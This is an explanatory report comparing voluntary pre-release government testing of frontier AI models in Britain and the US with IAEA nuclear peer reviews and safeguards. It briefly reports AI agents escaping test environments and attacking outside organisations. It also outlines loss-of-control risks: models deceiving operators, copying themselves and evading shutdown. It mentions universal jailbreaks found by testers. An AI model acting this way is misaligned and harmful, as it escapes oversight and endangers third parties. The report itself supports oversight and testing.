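# Voluntary pre-release access to AI models for government institutes, compared with nuclear peer review and safeguards

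## Government testing of AI models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text, code and images, after which it can write software, answer questions in science and, when it runs as an "agent", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that build such models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them, are the frontier developers. The edges of the category are loose. The British government admitted as much in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its testing institute, which also covers narrower systems where the potential for harm is high. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's first home.)

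Britain and the United States each announced a small government body in November 2023 to test AI models. Some of the testing happens under pre-deployment access, in which the developer lets the testers use and examine a model before anyone can buy or download it. The testers then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, and how well its guardrails work. Guardrails are protections that make a model or its service refuse or block harmful requests. This testing depends on agreements that developers are free to refuse.

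### Why governments want to look first

Cyber attack is the danger with the clearest measured trend. The British institute has tested models on the same kinds of hacking task year after year. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government release of December 2025, reports that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that would require a human to have up to ten years of experience. These figures soon became dated, and by August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside organisations, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

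The worry with chemical and biological weapons is "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Uplift is hard to measure because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning the same procedure can make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the US testing body on a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions and tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best models answered about 67 per cent correctly, and models mostly answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Answering chemistry questions correctly is still far from producing a weapon. DSIT's December 2025 release contained a more worrying finding, that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they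 could not previously do.

Loss of control is the most disputed of the dangers. The concern is that a model could deceive the people operating it, copy itself to other machines or work around attempts to stop it. The evidence is less direct than for the other dangers, so officials hedge their claims. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that the British institute believes capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee them. He added that the institute is not certain of this, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

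If a government finds a weakness in a model before release, the developer can repair it before criminals find it. The government could instead wait and test the released product, as any customer can, but release is sometimes irreversible because nobody can reliably recall a model that users have widely copied.

In 2023, DSIT argued that governments should test AI models because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It added that only governments can test for national security risks, since the work requires very sensitive knowledge. That claim is slightly overstated, because developers also test for weapons knowledge, but a company can't normally check its model's answers against a state's classified files.

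A government needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, however expert its own staff are, because the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, are on the developer's computers. DSIT acknowledged in the founding paper that the institute's work would depend on access, and pointed to a pledge by leading companies to give its predecessor priority access. Britain is in an especially weak position because the major developers are American-owned, including Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. When Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced new tests in October 2026, he described Britain as "reliant on someone else's technology" and therefore obliged to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

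### The British institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce became the institute that November, with a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its job was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on making them safe, and help companies, governments and the public exchange information. Its first list of things to evaluate included misuse, loss of control and the strength of guardrails, as well as social harms such as biased outputs and effects on democracy.

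In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, under which the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. The institute's remit narrowed only partly, since its description of its research still includes how AI could influence people's views and how society might become more resilient. The change of name made little difference to the testing of frontier models before release.

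In July 2026, Burnham's government broke up DSIT and shared out its functions. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. UK AISI (used from here on for the institute under both its names) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

### The US centre

The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), its first mandate included privacy, algorithmic discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content, as well as standards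 for testing models.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been passing for national security, CIO Dive reported. He narrowed its domestic work to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and widened its foreign work to include investigating foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing.

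Testing continued through considerable political change. In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, including some of models still unreleased at the time.

In the autumn of 2026 the body was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST has since used the term in its technical work, asking for comments that November on a draft entitled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Below, "the US centre" refers to the body under all three names.

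The US centre for AI safety was in a shaky position in late 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that the acting head also runs NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that findings might be softened to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre standing and money. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how individual models performed.

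The US centre certainly lacks money. The same report puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The comparison probably overstates the gap in what the two can do, since evaluators from other American agencies join the US centre's tests and may not appear in its budget. Even so, it is odd that the US, where the developers are based, spends far less on testing their models than Britain, which has to ask foreign companies for access.

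### Neither is a regulator

Neither body can order a developer to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. In a 2023 paper, DSIT wrote that the British institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations are not pass/fail tests, and that it would not designate any system as safe or bear responsibility for release decisions. NIST describes the changes that follow from the US centre's tests as "voluntary product improvements".

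The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. UK AISI and the US centre do something like the crash tests, but the developer decides whether to act on the results unless another part of government steps in. A House of Commons committee has found this inadequate. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee counts the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical weaknesses and wants a regulator separate from UK AISI.

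### What a test is for

The absence of legal force matters more for some purposes than for others, as nuclear peer review shows. In a peer review, nuclear professionals visit a plant, at the request of the plant or a state, to find weaknesses and recommend improvements. Suppose visitors from other plants notice that the night shift has been skipping a check on a backup pump, and the managers change the routine. The plant is safer even if the managers picked the dates, decided which buildings to open and kept the report to themselves, because the improvement does not depend on convincing anyone outside the plant.

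If a rival state suspects the plant of supplying material for a bomb, the visit gives that state almost no reassurance, however honest the visitors were, because managers who choose the dates and buildings can avoid showing anything incriminating. The rival needs evidence that the plant and its government could not have shaped, which requires inspectors who have a right to enter, take their own measurements and answer to someone other than their hosts.

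The plant's own government is somewhere between the two. It wants to know how the plant is performing, and it can accept gaps in a review if it knows where they are. If it dislikes the findings, it can ask again or legislate.

An outside examination can improve practice, inform one's own government, or provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim made by someone else. One examination can serve all three purposes, but their demands conflict. A company that expects its weaknesses to reach a rival or the newspapers has a reason to show examiners less. Keeping the findings private therefore helps improvement, but it leaves everyone else with less evidence.

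AI testing divides in the same way. When UK AISI finds a way round a model's guardrails and the developer fixes it, users are better off even if neither party mentions it. DSIT's 2025 release gives some sign of progress. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting past a model's rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though the figure doesn't show how much of this was due to the institute and how much to the developers. Briefing ministers on what an unreleased model can do provides information. Assurance, such as giving officials in Beijing good reason to believe a British statement about an American model, is much harder to provide.

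NIST said its 2026 agreements were meant to share information, improve products, and give government a clear understanding of what AI can do and how international competition stands. These purposes fall under the first two headings. British ministers have promised more. In 2023, DSIT spoke of "publicly accountable evaluations" and of laying foundations for international governance, and it noted that some of its ideas for sharing information had parallels in nuclear power. Burnham went further in 2026. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he offers UK AISI's expertise to other countries and calls for independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks. These promises are made to people who will not be present at the tests, and they rely on access that developers give voluntarily.

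### Two meanings of "safeguards"

The word "safeguards" complicates comparisons of the two fields because it means different things in each. In AI, it usually means the protections around a model, which DSIT describes as those that "make sure AI behaves as intended". These protections are part of what testers examine. In the nuclear field, it means the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear organisation, uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

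Because "safeguards" means different things in the two fields, the same sentence can be read in opposite ways. NIST reports that developers frequently give the US centre models with "reduced or removed safeguards". To an AI specialist, this describes unusually generous access, because testers can see what the model would do without restrictions. A nuclear inspector could take it to mean that inspections had been cut back or cancelled.

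From here on, "safeguards" refers only to nuclear safeguards, and "guardrails" refers only to the technical protections around an AI model, even where the original source calls them "safeguards". Politicians use "guardrails" more loosely, as Burnham does for the four principles he wants the G20 countries to adopt.

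## How nuclear peer review and nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA runs both peer reviews, in which experts visit nuclear plants that have asked for advice, and safeguards inspections, in which inspectors visit states that have promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Experts and inspectors may read the same records. An expert who finds gaps in a logbook recommends a better way of keeping it, while an inspector has to consider whether the gaps hide missing plutonium.

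### An OSART mission from request to follow-up

In October 2012, an Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) from the IAEA spent two and a half weeks at Mühleberg, a nuclear power plant in Switzerland. The IAEA has offered OSART missions since 1982 to any member state with nuclear power plants. The IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022) set out the procedure, though the Mühleberg team used an earlier edition.

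The plant's operator requests a mission through its national regulator or another government body, 18 to 24 months ahead, and proposes the dates. The team leader and the plant's managers then meet at the plant, usually at least a year before the visit, and agree on what the team will review. The standard list has ten areas, including operations, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency preparedness, but the host can ask for changes.

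The team leader and deputy always come from the IAEA's staff. The other reviewers, up to 16 according to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, come from outside the agency. Each should have at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field, and five in a supervisory or managerial post in the area under review. Nobody from the host country may join the team.

The plant first compares its own practice with the IAEA's safety standards and sends the team an information package at least a month before the visit. If the plant finds a weakness, it can tell the team about the weakness and how it plans to fix it, and the team judges whether the plan is reasonable.

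On site, the reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work. They give priority to watching because documents show what managers intend, while a reviewer standing beside a maintenance crew can see whether the crew follows the procedure. Every afternoon, the reviewers go over the day's facts with their counterparts at the plant to agree on them. A plant employee can also sit in on the team's daily meeting and correct misunderstandings.

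Each finding must state one basic problem, the facts behind it, its consequence for safety and the IAEA standard that the plant falls short of. Recommendations must use the word "should", and suggestions, which are milder, must use "should consider". The team describes the performance the plant ought to reach and leaves the method to the managers. It does not pass or fail the plant, and the IAEA does not treat a mission as an evaluation of a plant's overall safety. In its 2018 report on Torness, a Scottish plant, the IAEA warns readers against inferring judgements that the team did not intend.

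The plant and its regulator can comment on the draft report before the IAEA finishes it. The IAEA sends the final version to the host state and lifts its own restrictions on the report after 90 days unless the state asks it not to. Publication is common in Britain. For example, the IAEA and the British government both published the report on an October 2023 mission to the Heysham 2 plant, according to Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2024).

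A smaller team usually returns 12 to 18 months later for about a week. It sorts each finding into "resolved", "satisfactory progress" or "insufficient progress". A finding counts as resolved only if the plant has dealt with the root cause, not just the examples the first team saw. If more than half of a long list of findings show insufficient progress, the IAEA, which cannot return without an invitation, recommends that the state invite it back again.

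By the follow-up visit to Mühleberg in June 2014, the plant had resolved or made satisfactory progress on every finding, NS Energy reported. For example, the utility had strengthened its monitoring of the plant, and the plant had further reduced radiation doses to workers. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission to the Mühleberg Nuclear Power Plant* (2015) covers both visits, so outsiders can compare the first team's findings with the second team's assessment of the plant's response.

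Mühleberg seems to be typical. The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and concluded that operators act promptly on findings, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. But the IAEA was assessing its own service, and operators who invite reviewers are probably more willing than most to take advice. National regulators can also put pressure on operators in ways the IAEA cannot. After a mission to Borssele in the Netherlands, the Dutch regulator said it would monitor the plant's response and compare the report with its own findings (World Nuclear News' *IAEA assesses operational safety at Dutch reactor*).

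### Reviews by other operators

Nuclear operators also review each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), formed after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. According to the IAEA's *Operators* page, WANO has no regulatory role and no direct association with governments, and its members include every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, WANO members are obliged to host peer reviews, and WANO aims to review plants every four years, with a follow-up after two. An operator is formally free to leave WANO, but it can't easily remain a member while refusing reviews.

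The biggest difference from an OSART mission is that WANO keeps its findings about individual plants confidential, partly because its reviewers depend on what ordinary workers tell them. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, a WANO representative claims that confidentiality allows reviewers to be "far more aggressive and forthright". He contrasts this with the IAEA, which he says has to publicise its OSART findings. A host state can actually keep an OSART report restricted, but the difference in practice is large.

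Peer reviews are kept secret from outsiders but expose operators to a good deal of scrutiny within the industry. After a review, WANO gives the operator's chief executive a numerical rating comparing the plant's safety with that of the rest of the world's nuclear industry (Nuclear Plant Journal (2018)). Peter Prozesky, then head of WANO, told the EPRI Journal (2017) that he wanted chief executives to discuss their ratings with each other. They have a strong reason to care about a badly run competitor, because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against every operator.

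The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, does similar work in the United States. It also grades plants confidentially, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

It is hard to check whether confidentiality makes these reviews more effective, because most of the people who can read the reports also run the system.

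### Safeguards, from declaration to conclusion

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which let the IAEA check the nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. The standard terms for safeguards agreements are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153 after its document number. An agreement on these terms lasts as long as the state stays in the treaty.

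The stated aim of nuclear safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or unknown purposes, and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion means using material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022). A "significant quantity" is roughly what a state would need for one bomb. Bunn's *International Safeguards* lists it as 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

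The state starts by declaring what it has. Its initial report must list all the nuclear material that the agreement covers, and it has to keep the IAEA informed of changes after that. The state also divides its facilities into "material balance areas", which are zones where it can measure everything that enters or leaves. For each zone, the accounts produce one crucial number:

*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured*

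Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. Its records should then show 90 kilograms. If a physical count finds 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Imprecise instruments and material stuck to pipes can cause such a gap without any theft, so the IAEA has to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

Accounting gets weaker as plants get bigger. A measurement error of 1 per cent hardly matters in a small laboratory, but in a plant that processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year it comes to 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and surveillance. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the container since the last visit, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. According to the IAEA, the surveillance equipment includes cameras and detectors for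 movement, radiation and changes in a reactor's power.

During inspections, IAEA staff compare the state's reports with the facility's records, make their own measurements, check the instruments and obtain samples for analysis. In routine inspections, they may visit only "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed on in advance. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for facilities with the most sensitive material and a week for others, but it may carry out some inspections unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors, and its officials can accompany those it accepts.

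INFCIRC/153 caps the time inspectors spend on routine inspections. For a plant handling plutonium, the usual maximum is 30 × √*E* person-days a year, where *E* is the amount of plutonium in kilograms. The maximum for a plant with 400 kilograms is therefore 600 person-days, and having four times as much plutonium only doubles it.

If the IAEA thinks it still lacks the information it needs, it can request a special inspection, which may cover places outside the usual list. The state must discuss the request at once. If the state refuses access, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it.

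Every year the IAEA's staff evaluate all this evidence and draw a conclusion about each state. Outsiders see only a summary. INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass on what it learns, with a narrow exception for the Board and for staff who need to know. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), which was addressed to the Board, is marked "For official use only" on its cover. Safeguards therefore resemble WANO reviews in their secrecy more than one might expect, but the IAEA answers to other governments as well as the one it has inspected.

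If the Board finds that the IAEA can't verify that no diversion has taken place, it can report this to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council. It doesn't need to prove that the state is building a bomb, so a state can't escape an adverse finding just by withholding the decisive evidence.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In its declaration to the IAEA the following month, it said it had separated a small amount of plutonium from used reactor fuel once, in 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste from the process. By July, the results did not match North Korea's account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

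Plutonium and the waste from separating it both contain a mix of isotopes (variants of the same element) that depends on the fuel they came from. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared North Korea's plutonium and waste samples to "two gloves which don't match". There had to be plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and waste that it had not shown. The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but the IAEA could not tell from it whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

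The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no larger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992, IAEA officials visited a suspicious building that their hosts described as having one storey. Satellite pictures later showed a lower floor hidden by landscaping. At a second site, which had the layout of a waste store, someone had covered the ground with earth and planted trees and shrubs. According to the United Nations, the satellite pictures came from the United States.

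On 9 February 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection of the two sites, its first such request for an undeclared location. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and objecting to the use of third-party information. The IAEA replied that a military label could not exempt a site from inspection if there was reason to think it was relevant to the agreement. The Board viewed the satellite images in a closed session and called on North Korea to grant access.

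North Korea instead announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. It referred both findings to the Security Council. The UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution on 11 May. A month later, North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect (WISE International).

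The referral did not open the two sites or stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. But the IAEA had used physical samples to show that North Korea's declaration was inconsistent, and when the government blocked further checks, the agency informed every other member through a formal finding. OSART reviews are voluntary, so a plant can decline one without breaching an obligation.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

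North Korea was the second shock to the safeguards system in a short time. The first was Iraq, which had run a secret weapons programme despite having a standard safeguards agreement. The IAEA acknowledged that the system had focused mainly on what states declared. Some of the remedies needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its INFCIRC/153 agreement.

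The protocol helps inspectors look for anything a state has left out of its declaration. A state must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, which INFCIRC/153 leaves out, and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and collect environmental samples, such as dust from a wall, that may contain particles revealing undeclared nuclear activity.

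States can refuse the protocol, but refusing limits what the IAEA can conclude about them each year. If a state has only an INFCIRC/153 agreement, the IAEA can conclude that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can conclude that *all* the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use only if the protocol is in force and the IAEA's evaluation has found no sign of undeclared activity. A reader who misses the word "declared" could take the first conclusion as a much stronger assurance than the IAEA intended.

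### Voluntary offers by nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons to accept safeguards: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. During the negotiations in 1967, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to this unequal treatment, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and the IAEA*. The United States and Britain offered to accept safeguards on their nuclear activities, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain's first agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980.

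Under these voluntary-offer agreements, the state lists eligible facilities and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The inspections themselves look much the same as elsewhere. The European Commission (1979) expected the British rules to produce the same practical results as the rules for states without nuclear weapons.

The inspections can show that the material in a chosen facility is where its owner says it is, but they can't rule out that Britain or America is making nuclear weapons. They also put some of the same burden on the nuclear powers' industries as on their competitors'. A host country that writes the list of eligible facilities can keep embarrassing sites off it, but it can't tell which of the others inspectors will pick, so it has a reason to keep them all in order.

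### Five questions to ask of any review

What an outsider can learn from a review depends on who can start or stop it, what the reviewer may see, who controls the evidence, who is told the findings and what follows a bad one. Switzerland could have kept the IAEA's experts away from Mühleberg by not inviting them. North Korea opened its laboratory but closed off two other sites, and the decisive evidence in that case came from the IAEA's own samples and another country's satellites. WANO's ratings may influence a chief executive but can't reassure a neighbour who never hears of them. A bad finding may lead to anything from a suggestion to a Security Council session.

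| | OSART mission | WANO review | INFCIRC/153 safeguards | Voluntary offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start or stop it? | The operator and its state, by inviting the team or not | WANO sets the cycle; members have a duty to host | The IAEA, while the state remains in the treaty | The state lists facilities and can remove them; the IAEA chooses among them |
| What may the reviewer see? | The areas that both sides agreed on | The plant's daily work and the staff who do it | Declared material at set points, and more if a special inspection goes ahead | Material at the chosen facilities |
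| Who controls the evidence? | Mostly the plant, though reviewers watch the work themselves | Mostly the plant, though reviewers talk to its workers | The state keeps the accounts; the IAEA measures and samples independently | As under INFCIRC/153, within the chosen facilities |
| Who gets the result? | The host and its regulator, then the public unless the state objects | The operator; chief executives share some results | The state and the IAEA Board; others get a summary | The state and the IAEA; others get a summary |
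| What follows from a bad one? | Recommendations, and a follow-up if the host invites one | Pressure from other operators | A Board finding and possible referral to the Security Council | Diplomatic embarrassment, but no proof of a forbidden weapons programme |

The table suggests that "voluntary" is less simple than it seems. WANO membership is voluntary, yet its reviews are hard to avoid. Joining the NPT was also voluntary, and North Korea tried to escape its obligations by withdrawing. AI testing resembles an OSART mission at the first step because it needs the developer's consent, but that alone doesn't determine the table's other four answers.

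### Where the comparison with AI is weak

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of the analyses stress the idea's limits: the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies dominate AI, and governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because finding out why a nuclear method would fail is itself a lesson, which is a good reason to study the comparison but does not justify copying the IAEA.

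*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises the question of what the examined party receives in return for accepting checks, using Klein and Patrick's study of the NPT as a model for AI as its example. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in exchange for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. An AI developer that already has the technology needs some other reason to accept intrusive checks.

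Government institutes are also not peers of AI developers, because they don't sell frontier models. The people who reviewed Mühleberg had experience of running the kind of operation they were examining, and could take good ideas back to their own organisations. A developer that admits a weakness to a government institute is also admitting it to a government that might one day regulate it, whereas WANO stays separate from governments. A closer equivalent to WANO would have OpenAI's engineers review Anthropic, and the two chief executives compare their ratings.

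OSART missions show that operators can be candid even with some official involvement. IAEA staff lead the team, the request goes through a government body, and the national regulator attends the final meeting and receives the report. Government testers can therefore reproduce much of the procedure, but not the pressure from competitors who fear sharing the blame for an accident.

The comparison is also difficult because AI testers mainly examine a product, while peer reviewers examine how people run a plant. The closest nuclear equivalent is the pre-operational OSART mission, which normally takes place within six months of the first planned loading of fuel, but it examines the organisation as well as the equipment. According to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), plant managers have little practical guidance on pre-operational reviews, and the industry has not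 systematically collected the lessons from new plants.

Part of the answer is that safeguards inspectors do test an object when they analyse a sample of plutonium. Reviewers could also pay more attention to how AI developers work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) draws on the IAEA's visits to assess safety culture, and suggests that auditors could examine a developer's risk assessments and emergency procedures. In a study that Hatz describes, Stein and colleagues propose that private auditors check governance and security under public oversight, while public bodies carry out the most safety-critical model tests. Findings about how a company works might also stay relevant for longer than findings about one model, since the company could release its next model within months.

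The most serious objection to the comparison is that dangerous capability can't be measured the way nuclear material can. A safeguards inspector can compare the amount of material that entered a room with the amount that left it, and knows how much missing material would be alarming, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The score in an AI evaluation depends on which tasks the testers choose and how skilfully they get the model to perform, and there is no agreed equivalent threshold for hacking ability.

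Some researchers propose counting the specialised chips that AI developers use instead. Among the works in Hatz's review, Baker argues that the problems of verifying AI agreements could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on these chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on chips, but point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing a trained model's weights creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Counting chips may show who could train a powerful model, but it does not measure what a particular model can do.

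In North Korea, the IAEA found that its samples and the country's declaration could not both be right. That was enough to challenge the declaration, although the IAEA couldn't tell whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. An AI tester can likewise disprove a developer's claim without a unit for measuring danger. If the developer states that its model refuses to help with a certain attack and the tester gets that help, the statement is false. A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because AI testers have no equivalent of the opening stock from which nuclear inspectors calculate how much material might be missing.

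## Who grants access, on what terms, and who can withhold it

### Bletchley and the refusals of 2024

The British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A group of governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, agreed there that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Britain published the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's own summary of a discussion. Nobody signed a contract, and a company could legally withhold its next model from government testers.

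Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic had released new models without letting UK AISI test them first, and that OpenAI and Meta were about to do the same. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

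Whether the developers broke a promise is debatable. They had agreed to collaborate on testing in general, and they could argue that this didn't commit them to handing over any particular model. Either way, refusing brought them little more than some critical headlines.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, the US centre announced its first agreements with developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. NIST described them as memoranda of understanding under which the centre would receive major new models before and after their release. A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do. Whether any clause is legally binding depends on the wording, which NIST did not publish with the announcement.

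In May 2026, the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as partners. NIST disclosed at the same time that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Outsiders do not know which terms changed after the change of president.

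According to NIST's outline, the agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, support testing in classified settings, and are flexible so that the parties can respond quickly to advances in AI. NIST did not specify how early a developer must hand over a model, which models the agreements cover, what either side may publish or how a developer can leave. If a company quietly withheld a model, an outsider could not tell whether it had breached the agreement or acted within the flexibility it allows.

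### UK AISI's arrangements

The British government has said even less about the terms on which UK AISI tests models. The memoranda of understanding it published with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 are not legally binding. They mostly cover the use of AI in public services and the economy, and mention UK AISI only in general terms. UK AISI has also announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In the autumn of 2026, it referred to its "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers, a phrase that does not specify whether anyone has any obligations under them.

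Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development (Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026)). But years of generous access did not give UK AISI a right to access the next model. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

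In July 2026, Oxford researchers warned Parliament that Britain's access to advanced AI depends on commercial relationships that foreign companies can change or end. They estimated that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. The warning was about access to AI in general, but within two months it also applied to testing.

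### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow down innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare, among other things, a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides whether a model has reached that threshold.

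The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government's access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

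Under the order, the access period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does, though press reports often describe it as 30 days' access before release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 July and to everyone else on 1 August, it could give the government access from 1 June, or only from 30 June, and be within the terms either way. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

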